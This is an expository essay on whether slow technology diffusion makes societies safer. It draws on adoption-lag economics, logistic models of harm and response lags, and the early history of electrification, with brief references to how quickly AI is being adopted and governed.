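# Slow diffusion and adoption lags as a source of technological safety

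## What diffusion is, how long it has taken, and why that might make technology safer

Technology diffusion is the process by which a new tool or method spreads through a population of people, firms or countries. Economists study it mainly to explain growth, because an invention makes people richer only if it is used. It also matters for safety. Railways, electricity and cars all killed people in their early years, and all took decades to reach most of the population. One explanation for why societies survived such technologies is that their slow spread left time to notice the harm and respond before most people were exposed to it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have revived this idea in their "normal technology" view of artificial intelligence, which holds that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that ordinary means can keep it under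 control.

Writers on the subject, following the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, split the life of a technology into three stages. Invention is the first demonstration that a thing can work, innovation is its first commercial use, and diffusion is its spread after that. Grübler (1996), in *Time for a Change*, took nuclear power as an example. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago showed in 1942 that a controlled chain reaction was possible. Sixteen years later, a plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began generating power for sale. By the time Grübler wrote, more than a hundred reactors supplied about a fifth of American electricity. Major innovations typically take fifteen to forty years to get from invention to first commercial use, and most inventions never get that far.

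Adoption is the decision of one person, firm or agency to use a technology, while diffusion is the social process by which the share of adopters grows. Nelles, Salihu and colleagues, in *Lessons from the History of Technology Diffusion and Adoption*, complain that people often conflate the two. The distinction is useful because a technology can spread slowly even when the decision to adopt it is easy, if people are slow to hear about it.

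The share of adopters usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. It stays nearly flat for years while a few enthusiasts use the technology, rises as the mainstream joins in, climbs fastest around the halfway mark, and flattens when only the reluctant remain. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), trace the study of such curves to Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 fitted them to the spread of hybrid corn in the American Midwest. Economists explain the shape in two main ways. One is that adopters differ, and large firms or firms with skilled staff find the technology worth having sooner. The other is that adopters learn from each other, so uncertainty falls as use rises. This learning matters for safety because news of injuries can spread through the same channels as news of benefits.

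### The safety claim, step by step

At first only a few people use the technology, so exposure (the number of people or uses open to its harm at a given time) is small. Some of these early users are harmed, and somebody notices, connects the harm to the technology and makes it known. Engineers then change the design, or legislators and insurers change the rules. Most people adopt the technology only after these improvements.

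Any of these steps can fail. Some harms have a long latency, with years between exposure and visible damage, so most eventual users may have adopted the technology before anyone falls ill. Early users can also be a poor guide to the risks for later ones. Fink and colleagues describe them as having more technical expertise or more appetite for risk than those who follow, which suggests that they may cope with faults that would injure a beginner, or not report injuries that a cautious buyer would. There is also a response lag between the first clear sign of harm and a measure that reduces it. Slow diffusion helps only if that measure arrives while a good share of eventual users have yet to adopt the technology.

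American steam railways fit poorly with the claim that slow diffusion makes technology safer. Grübler found that the network took 55 years to grow from 10% to 90% of its final length. It was obvious early on that sparks from wood-burning locomotives set fire to forests and settlements. Inventors registered more than a thousand patents for "smoke-spark arresters" during the nineteenth century, but Grübler calls the search futile and says the solution came only when diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam. Slow diffusion gives engineers time to look for a fix, but some problems can't be solved with the engineering available at the time.

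### Why technologies spread slowly

Most of the recorded delays in adoption seem to come from cost and reorganisation. Fink and colleagues point out that a car is of little use without roads, filling stations and repair shops. Similarly, a firm that buys a new machine may have to retrain staff and rearrange work before the machine pays for itself. Nelles and colleagues divide a firm's decision into willingness to consider a technology, capability to implement it and capacity to absorb the disruption. A keen, well-funded firm can still delay because it cannot spare people from current orders.

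A comparison between the United States and the Soviet Union supports this reading. In *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, Grubler, Wilson and Nemet compare how long similar transport changes took in each. Replacing steam locomotives took 12 years in the United States and 13 in the Soviet Union. Upgrading existing track took 26 and 27 years. Building the railways took 54 years in the United States and, in two separate waves, 37 and 44 in the Soviet Union. The full set of canals, railways, roads and airways took about 80 years in both. Changes took longer when more equipment and organisation had to change. These pairs are too few to settle the matter, but if public caution had been the main cause of delay, a market democracy and a centrally planned dictatorship would probably have differed more than this.

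Concern about safety can also slow adoption, since buyers may hold off for fear of injury and regulators may withhold permission. Nelles and colleagues argue that attitudes to risk, along with values and reputation, affect a firm's whole view of a technology, including how it weighs the cost. Grübler argues that opposition can be constructive, because it can eliminate technologies that a society will not tolerate and push makers to improve the ones that survive. His examples fit the safety claim poorly, though, because resistance can slow a technology without anyone examining its dangers. The Luddites, who smashed textile machinery between 1811 and 1816, and the followers of "Captain Swing", who attacked threshing machines in 1830, were defending their livelihoods.

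In a staged rollout, people release a technology in steps, and each step depends on the results of the last. In clinical trials, for example, researchers test a new drug on a small group of volunteers, then on larger groups of patients, before it goes on sale. The delay is deliberate, and someone is responsible for looking for harm at every step.

Cost, caution and staged rollouts each produce a long, gently rising adoption curve, so they are hard to tell apart on a graph. But the cause of a past delay affects what we can infer from it. Delay caused by cost is a by-product, and it shrinks when the technology gets cheaper or runs on equipment people already own, whether or not the technology is safe. Caution lasts while people perceive a danger, and it fades as they become familiar with the technology. A staged rollout lasts as long as someone with authority insists on it.

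The common argument that societies will absorb the next technology because they have absorbed every earlier one relies largely on technologies that spread slowly, mostly because of cost. If slow diffusion kept societies safe, that record is a poor guide to a technology that reaches most people in a few years. Speed may matter less if the protection came from good law, competent engineering or luck. Because survival is consistent with all of these explanations, the role of slow diffusion needs to be tested against particular cases.

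### How long diffusion has taken

Researchers measure how slowly a technology spreads in two main ways. The adoption lag is the time between its invention and its first use in a given place. The diffusion time is how long adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its final level.

The best-known estimates of adoption lags come from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds an average lag of 45 years. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 42 years. Their estimates vary widely, and a tenth of them exceed 82 years.

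| Technology | Invention year used | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |

*Estimates from Comin and Mestieri.*

Nobody has a reliable record of when each country first used each technology, so these economists infer the date from the shape of later growth. In their model, use rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then settles towards a steady trend, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply must have started late. Comin and Hobijn illustrated the method in an earlier draft, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), with merchant steam and motor ships, which they dated to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. But a Japanese steam warship, the Kanrin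 Maru, crossed the Pacific in 1860. The estimates are therefore a better guide to how far a country's merchant fleet trailed the leaders than to when its first steamship arrived. The method also fails fairly often, and Comin and Mestieri kept only the 65% of their country-technology pairs that gave plausible and precise estimates.

The 42 years mostly separate one country from another, so they gave no time to prepare to the people who lived where the technology started. The lag could help latecomers, though. Grübler observed that places which start late profit from the experience of the pioneers, and a country that imported cars in the 1950s could in principle also import brakes and traffic laws shaped by half a century of accidents. Latecomers now have less time to learn in this way. In the draft, Comin and Hobijn found that passenger aviation reached sub-Saharan Africa 22 years later than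 the average country, but that the most recent technologies arrived there only a year or two behind the average.

Diffusion time is the more relevant number for people within one country. Grübler assembled two samples of American cases covering transport, energy, farming, consumer goods and social changes such as literacy. The mean diffusion time was 57.5 years in the sample of 117 cases and 41 years in the sample of 265. A few very slow processes raise both means, and the most common durations were between 15 and 30 years. Canals took 31 years and surfaced roads 64, while cars replaced horses on American roads in about 12, which was among the faster cases. Grübler acknowledged that his samples included few short-lived phenomena such as clothing fashions, so the true distribution probably has more fast cases.

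Neither measure includes intensity of use, which is how much adopters use a technology once they have it. A country with a thousand cars and a country with ten million have both adopted the car, but their exposure to road accidents is very different. Comin and Mestieri estimated that the average country used its technologies at 47% of the Western level, and cars at only about 27%. They also found that over two centuries, poor countries caught up in when they adopted technologies but fell further behind in how much they used them. Exposure in those countries therefore grew much more slowly than the adoption dates alone would suggest. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies no longer followed the standard S-curve once intensity was counted.

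Fink and colleagues updated the estimates using 31 technologies, again in 139 countries. They find an average lag of 41 years and, for technologies from before 1990, they too find a widening gap in intensity. For later technologies they find the gap closing, with developing economies at 135% of the rich-country level for 4G mobile networks. That reversal is somewhat doubtful because it rests on three generations of mobile network, and the underlying data include everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

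### Whether diffusion is speeding up

Diffusion has clearly sped up, as measured by adoption lags. In the draft, Comin and Hobijn calculated that a technology invented ten years later than another had an average adoption lag 4.3 years shorter. The trend was almost the same before 1950 as after, so the acceleration began long before computers. Comin and Mestieri found that lags shrank by about 1.1% for each later year of invention in non-Western countries and 0.8% in Western ones. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, rich economies once adopted new technologies 20 to 80 years ahead of the global average, but that lead has since shrunk.

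Grübler looked at diffusion time and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He held that no single technology spread faster than its predecessors had, other things being equal, and that society changed faster only because more technologies were spreading at once. For example, cars took 12 years to replace horses, and catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, took 12 years to spread some sixty years later. The times probably match because a working horse and a car each last ten to twelve years and owners replace them when they wear out. The two conclusions are compatible, because a technology can reach a country sooner than earlier ones did and then spread there at the same pace. But Grübler wrote in 1996, before most people had a mobile phone or an internet connection, and his finding doesn't cover products that need no new hardware.

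The measured lag depends heavily on the chosen invention date. These models take the arrival date from the data and subtract the invention year to get the lag, so an earlier invention year lengthens the lag by the same amount. Comin and Mestieri date the internet from 1983, which gives an average lag of 6 years. Dating it from 1969, when its forerunner ARPANET carried its first message, would raise that to about 20. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the first silicon cell in 1954, so its lag of 56 years includes decades of development. They date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, so its lag of 2 years leaves out earlier development. Electric cars have a lag of 37 years, counted from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although customers could buy an electric car in the 1890s.

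Comin and Hobijn's series also stop in 2003, so the measured lag for a technology from 1983 cannot exceed twenty years, and countries it had not yet reached drop out of the average. This must somewhat exaggerate how fast recent technologies spread. It probably does not explain the whole trend, since the same slope appears among older technologies, which had far more time to spread before the data ended.

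How long a transition seems to take also depends on what is counted. Grubler and colleagues raised this in a dispute with the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, who had collected examples of rapid energy transitions. In Brazil, cars that run on either petrol or ethanol made up about 90% of new sales by 2009, but only 40% of the cars on the road in 2010, when ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport. Grubler and colleagues also objected that Sovacool measured transitions only up to a 25% share, while the historical literature measures them up to 50%. They estimated that this halved his times. They were right that the lower threshold shortens the times, but on a strict logistic curve that starts from 1%, the reduction is closer to a quarter.

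The difference between sales and stock matters for safety because remedies also have to diffuse. American regulation put catalytic converters into all new cars within a year, but it then took ten years for 80% of the cars on the road to have one, and twenty years for 98%. So although slow turnover limits exposure to a new hazard, it also keeps people exposed to an old one after engineers have solved it.

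The early, flat part of the adoption curve is perhaps the most relevant to the safety claim, because users are few and mistakes do little harm. Grubler and colleagues call this the formative phase. They cite work by Bento and Wilson, who measured it from the first regular commercial sales to the point where 2.5% of potential users have adopted, and found that it lasted 22 years on average across 16 energy technologies. Nuclear power and jet aircraft went through it relatively quickly. Both emerged around the Second World War with military customers who cared little about price, which suggests that a sufficiently determined buyer can shorten the period when learning from mistakes does the least harm.

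### Cultural lag and the dilemma of control

Slow diffusion may not make a technology safer if the institutions that govern it adapt even more slowly. The American sociologist William Ogburn argued in *Social Change* (1922) that machines and other material things change first, and that the laws, customs and institutions that ought to govern them follow after a delay, which he called cultural lag. His main example was industrial accidents. Although mechanisation was gradual, factory machinery injured American workers for decades while the courts went on applying liability rules from an age of small workshops, which left the injured to bear the losses. The states began to pass lasting compensation laws only around 1910.

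Ogburn's argument is compatible with the safety claim. If institutions need thirty years to respond however fast a technology spreads, one that spreads over sixty years harms fewer people in the meantime than one that spreads over ten. But his argument does rule out the assumption that slow diffusion guarantees a timely response. It also gives a reason to worry about acceleration, since nothing in his account makes legislatures act faster when technology changes faster.

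The British writer David Collingridge described a harder problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so bound up with the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the first decade of the twentieth century, which thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. Better procedure would hardly have helped the commissioners, because the harms that came to matter most depended on there being millions of cars, and there were not yet that many to observe.

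Slow diffusion eases this dilemma only where the harm becomes visible before people depend on the technology. A defect that injures one user in a hundred will be noticed that early, but harms that arise only at scale will not. For those harms, slow diffusion may even make matters worse, because it gives people longer to arrange their lives around the technology. In Grübler's account of American cars, the long diffusion itself created the settlement patterns and habits of an "automobile society", and the suburbs that cars made possible then generated demand for more cars.

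Collingridge concluded that societies should not rely on foresight. He advised them to prefer technologies whose errors are easy to correct, and to keep alternatives available while they learn. This approach depends on reversibility, meaning how far a society can stop using a technology once it knows the harm. Reversibility varies even within a single technology. Grübler estimates that the United States scraps 99% of its vehicles within two to three decades, so it could in principle switch the entire fleet to a cleaner design in that time. But the fuel supply and delivery networks that such a fleet would need take longer to build than the cars take to wear out.

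## How the speed of adoption changes total harm

A simple model with invented inputs illustrates how much adoption to expect between the first sign of harm and an effective response. No real technology will follow it exactly.

### The logistic model

Let p be the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic, on which growth is proportional both to the share who have adopted and to the share who have not:

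dp/dt = b · p · (1 − p)

The constant b sets how steep the curve is. The odds, p/(1 − p), are easier to work with than p. They are the number of adopters for each person still to adopt, so they are 1/9 at 10% adoption and 9 at 90%. Dividing both sides of the equation by p(1 − p) shows that the logarithm of the odds rises by b every year. The odds therefore grow by a constant percentage each year, even while adoption speeds up and then slows down.

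Over the diffusion time T, which runs from 10% to 90% adoption, the odds multiply by 81. This means that e^(bT) = 81, or b = ln(81)/T, which is about 4.39/T. If an effective response comes L years after somebody notices the harm, the odds have meanwhile multiplied by e^(bL), and substituting for b gives

81^(L/T)

The number 81 comes only from choosing 10% and 90% as endpoints. Levinson shows in *The 'b's' Knees* that other common rules for dating the start and end of rapid growth amount to different windows, such as 12% to 88% or 21% to 79%. A narrower window gives a shorter T and a smaller multiplier, so the predicted adoption is the same, but values of L/T are not comparable between studies that used different windows.

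Suppose somebody notices a harm at 1% adoption, and institutions take 15 years to respond. If adoption takes 30 years to rise from 10% to 90%, the odds of adoption grow 9-fold before the response, from 1/99 to 9/99. That is an adoption share of about 8%, so more than nine in ten eventual users adopt after the response. If the same rise takes 4 years, the odds grow about 14 million-fold. Adoption is then almost complete, and the response can only help people who already use the technology. If institutions respond to this faster technology in 3 years instead of 15, the odds grow 27-fold and adoption is about 21%.

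The share would also be 21% for a technology with a diffusion time of 30 years and a response lag of 22.5 years, because it depends on the ratio of lag to diffusion time (L/T) and not on speed alone. When somebody notices the harm also matters.

| L/T | Adoption at response if noticed at 0.1% | If noticed at 1% | If noticed at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3% | 3% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 8% | 50% |
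| 0.75 | 3% | 21% | 75% |
| 1 | 8% | 45% | 90% |
| 2 | 87% | 99% | 99.9% |

Early notice helps a great deal when the response takes about as long as diffusion, and much less when the response takes twice as long.

Road safety gives a rough idea of a realistic value for L. *The development of traffic and traffic safety in six developed countries*, a 1991 paper, found that safety lagged ten years behind the growth of traffic, and interpreted the lag as the time needed to plan and carry out safety measures. If a harm is noticed at 1% adoption and the response comes ten years later, adoption by then would be 16% for a diffusion time of 15 years and 4% for one of 30, the two ends of Grübler's most common range. For a diffusion time of 4 years, it would be 99.8%. The ten-year figure comes from fitting curves to national totals, so it is weak evidence.

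Laws and repairs also take time to reach everyone, so a response is rarely a single event. Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, modeled institutions with their own logistic curve and measured the burden on society as the area between the two curves while technology is ahead. Kim took the timing from the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force 1.67 years after ChatGPT's release and was due to apply generally two years later. Starting a year earlier cut the area by 64%, while halving the two-year rollout cut it by 30%. Kim concluded that early timing matters more than fast enforcement. But the comparison is uneven, because starting a year earlier moves the midpoint of the institutional curve by a full year, while halving the rollout moves it by only six months. Per year gained at the midpoint, the two cut the area by about the same amount.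 L should probably be counted up to the time when most people comply with a measure, not to the date when it becomes law.

Early estimates of T can also be badly wrong. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) reviews threshold models, in which each person adopts once enough others have done so. These models produce the usual S-curve when thresholds follow a normal distribution. But small changes in the thresholds can lead to full adoption or to none, and adoption can stay low until a critical mass sets off a rapid cascade. Officials who see slow early adoption may therefore greatly overestimate how long diffusion will take.

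### Harms that continue with use

The adoption share is the right measure for a harm that strikes once, such as an allergic reaction to a first dose. Other harms, such as road accidents, recur for as long as people use the technology. For these, exposure builds up as the area under the adoption curve. Between an adoption share of p₀ and a later share of p₁, the area is

(T / ln 81) · ln[(1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)]

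where the unit is one year of use by all eventual adopters.

Because this formula multiplies by T, a slower technology causes more continuing harm at the same ratio of L to T. As adoption rises from 1% to 21%, a technology with a diffusion time of 4 years accumulates 0.21 years of full use. One with a diffusion time of 30 years accumulates 1.58 years, because adoption stays longer at each level. Slow diffusion still helps if the response lag is the same for both technologies. With a lag of 15 years, the slow technology accumulates 0.53 years of full use before the response, while the fast one accumulates 10.8 years.

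### How many people it takes to find a harm

So far the adoption share at which somebody notices the harm has been an assumption. For harms that appear immediately, a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three helps to estimate it. If none of n exposed people suffers a particular harm, one can be 95% confident that the risk is at most about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* and credited it to the statistician Hanley.

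If each person independently runs a risk r of harm, the chance that none of n people is harmed is (1 − r)^n. The upper bound on r is the value that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − r)^n = 0.05. For small r, ln(1 − r) ≈ −r, which gives r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. Ruling out a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 people, with none of them harmed.

A small number of uses without harm is weak evidence of safety. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel. The true rate of these outcomes could still have been as high as 0.4% in one series and 12% in another.

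The calculation doesn't include time, so the 30,000 people could start using the technology over one week or thirty years. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for driverless cars. The death rate for American driving was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to do this, while a thousand cars would cover the same distance in fifteen months.

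Slowness therefore does not reduce the exposure needed to detect an immediate harm. Its benefit comes afterwards, because fewer people adopt during the response lag. Suppose that 100 million people will eventually use a product that injures 1 in 10,000 of them at first use, and that doctors recognise the injury after 30,000 people have used it. About three people have been hurt by then, however fast the product is spreading. The number hurt by the time of the response varies enormously:

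| Diffusion time (years) | Response lag (years) | Users at response | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 270,000 | 27 |
| 4 | 3 | 800,000 | 80 |
| 4 | 15 | Nearly 100 million | 10,000 |

Thirty thousand is close to a best case, because three injuries are easy to overlook if the same illness has other causes. If 1% of people get the illness anyway and the product adds 1 case per 10,000 users, an ordinary statistical test would need about 16 million people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A harm like this may stay hidden until most people use the product, in which case slow diffusion would only postpone its discovery.

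Detecting some harms takes prolonged use as well as many users. ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline for drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States, covers drugs for the long-term treatment of conditions that do not threaten life. It calls for about 1,500 people to take a new drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. If those 100 patients get through the year without a serious side effect, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the yearly risk. Treating 1,200 patients for one month would provide the same number of patient-years but could not reveal a side effect that begins in the tenth month.

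Learning by use means finding out about harms only because people use the technology, while learning by waiting means finding out as time passes, whatever the level of use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both in a model of how fast a regulator should let a firm scale up a risky technology. They point out that the two kinds of learning can depend on each other, so a large, brief release and a small, long trial may together reveal less than large-scale use over a long period. This is a problem for any staged rollout, because a rare, delayed harm can go undetected in both the brief release and the small trial.

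### Whether risk falls with time or with use

Engineers and regulators often reduce risks gradually. Koornstra (1992), in *The Evolution of Mobility and Road Safety*, treated yearly harm as use multiplied by the risk per unit of use. In this model, harm rises as long as use grows by a larger percentage each year than risk falls.

On a logistic curve, use grows at a rate of b(1 − p), which shrinks as the adoption share p rises. If risk falls at a steady rate a, smaller than b, yearly harm peaks when the two rates are equal, at an adoption share of 1 − a/b. With risk falling by 5% a year, harm peaks at 66% adoption for a technology with a diffusion time of 30 years and at 95% for one with a diffusion time of 4 years. If both are equally dangerous at 1% adoption, peak yearly harm is about six times higher for the fast technology, because its risk has had only seven years to fall, compared with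 36 for the slow one.

This advantage depends on risk falling with time. If risk instead depends only on how much people have used the technology in total, the billionth mile is equally dangerous whether they reach it in five years or fifty. The total harm up to that mile is then the same at any speed of adoption, and slow diffusion only spreads it over more years.

Koornstra and another researcher, Minter, disagreed about which of these describes road traffic. Minter attributed the falling death rate to drivers' collective experience, measured by the total distance driven. Koornstra thought that societies adapt over time, because better roads, cars and rules take years to plan and introduce. His first reason was that death rates had fallen more than injury rates, which is hard to explain if drivers were simply learning to avoid crashes. His second was that curves based on time fitted the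 data at least as well as curves based on distance. The fit is weak evidence, since time and total distance rise together. The gap between deaths and injuries is stronger evidence, but only against the idea that drivers learned from their own experience. Engineers may still have needed a certain number of crashes to find out what to fix.

### Four conditions for protection

Slow diffusion reduces total harm when the harm grows with adoption, becomes visible early, and can be corrected or reversed, and when people respond to it faster than use grows. Each of these conditions has failed for some technologies.

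Keeping adoption at 1% protects almost nobody if a few users can cause most of the damage, as with a weapon. Slow adoption also offers little protection when one accident could ruin a whole society, because the argument for it relies on early failures being small enough for other people to survive and study. It may postpone the accident, but people have to make the technology safer without ever seeing one. They might learn from near misses or laboratory tests, but they would learn little from a clean record. A hundred years without a catastrophe shows only that a constant yearly risk is below about 3%, and nobody can shorten that test by recruiting more people, as a drug company can in a trial.

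Slow diffusion protects less against harms that take years to appear, because adoption continues in the meantime. Suppose again that T is 30 years and L is 15, but that the recognisable cases caused by exposure at 1% adoption take 20 years to appear. The odds of adoption then multiply over 35 years instead of 15, and adoption reaches 63% by the time of the response instead of 8%.

How much harm a response prevents depends on when it arrives, how far it reduces the risk to new users, and whether it also protects existing ones. A measure that arrives at 21% adoption and makes the technology completely safe for new users spares 79% of eventual users. One that arrives at 8% but only halves the risk prevents 46% of the eventual injuries. A slower response can be better if the extra time produces a much better remedy. If nobody can remove or repair what is already in use, early adopters stay exposed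 in both cases.

Societies can sometimes reduce a technology's harm without reversing its adoption. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes three ways to do this after an AI capability has spread. Societies can prevent dangerous uses, defend against the initial damage when one occurs, or limit the consequences afterwards. The same options exist for older technologies. A country that cannot give up cars can still restrict who drives them, require seat belts and run ambulances.

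A response also has to outpace the growth in use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly compares the interval at which important new AI capabilities reach users with the time needed to assess and respond to them. The paper notes that a response slower than the change does not prove that safeguards are inadequate, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or developers may delay deployment until controls are ready. The logistic example omits such protections, so it overstates the danger of a technology that enters a well-regulated field.

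Sometimes, though, a response begins only after enough damage has accumulated. Koornstra described communities rebuilding dangerous stretches of road in response to a growing number of accidents. If legislators act only after a thousand deaths, those thousand people die however slowly the technology spreads, and slow diffusion can save only some of those who would have died during the response lag. Slow diffusion also delays the response itself. Adoption takes about 16 years to climb from 0.1% to 1% when T is 30, but only two years when T is 4. If the public pays attention only once the yearly toll is high enough, a slowly spreading technology can kill people for decades without the toll reaching that level.

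The response lag may depend on how far the technology has spread. In an extension of their model, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that harms are harder to mitigate at large scale, which fits Collingridge's point that economies come to depend on the technologies they adopt. Fast diffusion then increases harm in two ways, because adoption grows more in each year of delay and the delay lasts longer. Wide use could also shorten the lag, since harm to millions of people attracts more money and attention than harm to thousands. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the technology.

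## Electricity and the growth of safety standards

Electricity is probably the best-known example of a technology that became much safer as it slowly spread. The first central power station in the United States opened on Pearl Street in New York on 4 September 1882. According to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, it began with 59 customers, and in 1940 more than a fifth of American homes still had no electric light. The share with lighting reached 94% in 1950, according to *Living Standards in U.S*, a newspaper summary of census results, and almost 99% by 1956. Electric motors replaced steam engines in factories over roughly the same period. Warren Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982) gives the capacity of each kind of engine, from which the motors' share can be calculated.

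| Period | Homes with electricity | Factory machine power from electric motors |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 3% | 5% |
| 1907–09 | 8% | 25% |
| 1919–20 | 35% | 53% |
| 1929–30 | 68% | 78% |
| 1939–40 | 79% | 86% |
| 1950 | 94% | – |

The share of homes with electricity took about 40 years to rise from 10% to 90%, longer than the 15 to 30 years most common in Grübler's samples. The national figures combine two waves, first in cities and then on farms. In 1932, more than 80% of urban homes had electricity but only 11% of farm homes did, because few companies would build miles of line to reach a handful of customers. Farms began to catch up after the federal government started lending money for rural lines in 1935, and by 1950 more than three-quarters of them had electricity.

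### Why factories took forty years

Power stations had been selling electricity since the early 1880s, but by 1900 it had done almost nothing for industrial productivity. The economic historian Paul David tried to explain this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) and in a longer essay, *Computer and Dynamo*. He argued that factory owners could not get most of the benefit just by buying a motor. They also had to change the building, the layout and the organisation of work.

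In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned steel shafts that ran along the ceiling for the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. According to History News Network's summary of David's paper, this is why factories stacked many floors around a central engine. Devine adds that the whole network turned all day even when few machines were in use, and that a breakdown could stop the entire plant.

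The first factory owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. At Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old belts and pulleys. This was worthwhile where the alternative was a small, inefficient steam engine, or where a distant waterfall could supply cheap power. Otherwise, a large steam engine was often cheaper. In the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and its own motor. General Electric used 43 such motors at its works in Schenectady, New York. Finally, factories gave every machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order in which the work passed through them, and builders could put up light, single-storey plants because they no longer had to support shafting.

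Owners had little reason to scrap buildings and shafts that still worked, so David thought much of the gain had to wait until they built new factories. This fits Devine's data, in which output per unit of capital in manufacturing halved between 1879 and 1919 and then rose by about half in the next ten years. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the acceleration after the First World War to a new kind of factory built around electric power. Large firms with professional managers also came to dominate American industry in this period, so electricity probably wasn't the only cause.

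Fear of electricity seems to have caused little of the delay. In at least one case, concern about safety was a reason to adopt a better form of it. In 1893, a cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, accepted General Electric's bid, although it was the most expensive, partly because its motors did not throw sparks into the lint-filled air. Any safety that came from slow adoption was therefore a by-product of the cost of rebuilding factories. The delay also exposed workers to the old hazards for longer, including fire, which could spread between floors through the ceiling holes made for belts.

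### Deaths under the wires of New York

Many of the people killed by electricity in the 1880s had never adopted it. In New York, the danger came mainly from companies that supplied arc lamps, which were very bright lights for streets and large halls. These companies strung high-voltage wires from poles already crowded with telegraph and telephone lines, whereas Edison's company had laid its low-voltage cables underground from the start. Linemen died repairing the wires, and passers-by died when they touched fallen ones. In April 1888, a boy of about fifteen who sold collar buttons from a tray was killed when he grabbed a wire dangling over East Broadway. Mandelstam, in *Invisible but Essential*, a history for New York schools, quotes a newspaper's comment that it was "almost a pity that it wasn't a millionaire", since a rich victim might have forced the wires underground.

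New York State had ordered the companies to bury their wires in 1884, and Edison had shown that this was possible. In March 1888, snow and falling trees brought down poles all over the city, according to the City University of New York's account of that year's blizzard. The companies kept resisting, and one threatened to leave the city if it had to bury its lines. On 11 October 1889, a Western Union lineman, John Feeks, died on the wires above a busy street corner, and his body hung there for more than an hour in front of thousands of people. The mayor, Hugh Grant, ordered the high-voltage arc lights off, as History News Network records. After further litigation, the courts stopped protecting the poles, and city workers began to cut the wires down. The response lag, from the law to its enforcement, was more than five years.

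Enforcement caused problems of its own. According to *Electric Lighting*, a newspaper report from February 1890, much of the city was dark at night, and one company had dismissed about 500 workers. Gas from leaking mains also collected in the new underground conduits and exploded, in one case throwing tons of pavement into the air. Edison had warned in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889) that burying high-voltage wires would only move the deaths to manholes and buildings. He preferred to ban alternating current, which his competitors sold and his company did not. According to CUNY's account, all the poles came down over the next few years, but Mandelstam found that many lines stayed overhead for decades. The two may describe different parts of the city.

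The number of deaths was small. The Auckland Star's *Deaths from Electricity* (1890) reported that American official records listed 116 people killed by electric-lighting wires in nine years, 25 of them in New York City in the last two. In a letter to Thomas Edison of 22 October 1889, the engineer Harold Brown gave national totals of 10 deaths in 1886, 19 in 1887 and 42 in 1888. He thought these totals were little more than half the true numbers, but he was campaigning against alternating current and had a reason to overstate the deaths. The Auckland Star also reported a trade journal's view that interested parties had exaggerated the danger.

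Even so, 25 deaths in two years among about 1.5 million New Yorkers is roughly 8 per million a year, in a city where very few homes had electricity. The share of homes with electricity was a poor measure of exposure, because anyone who walked down the street was exposed. The deaths also attracted far more attention than their number alone would have. A speaker in 1888, whose talk Today in Science History reproduces, complained that newspapers had barely mentioned the roughly 25 people killed by vehicles in New York's streets since January, while reporters made a sensation of every death by wire. In New York, the novelty of the deaths seems to have drawn public attention before the yearly toll was high, whereas the last section raised the possibility that the public ignores a slowly spreading technology until then.

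### Insurers, laboratories and codes

Fire insurers set rules before the city did. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters issued rules for electrical installations in 1881, when users still had to run their own generators. The Pearl Street power station opened the following year. Insurers could enforce such rules without a law by charging less to insure buildings that followed them and contained approved products, so careless owners paid for the extra risk every year.

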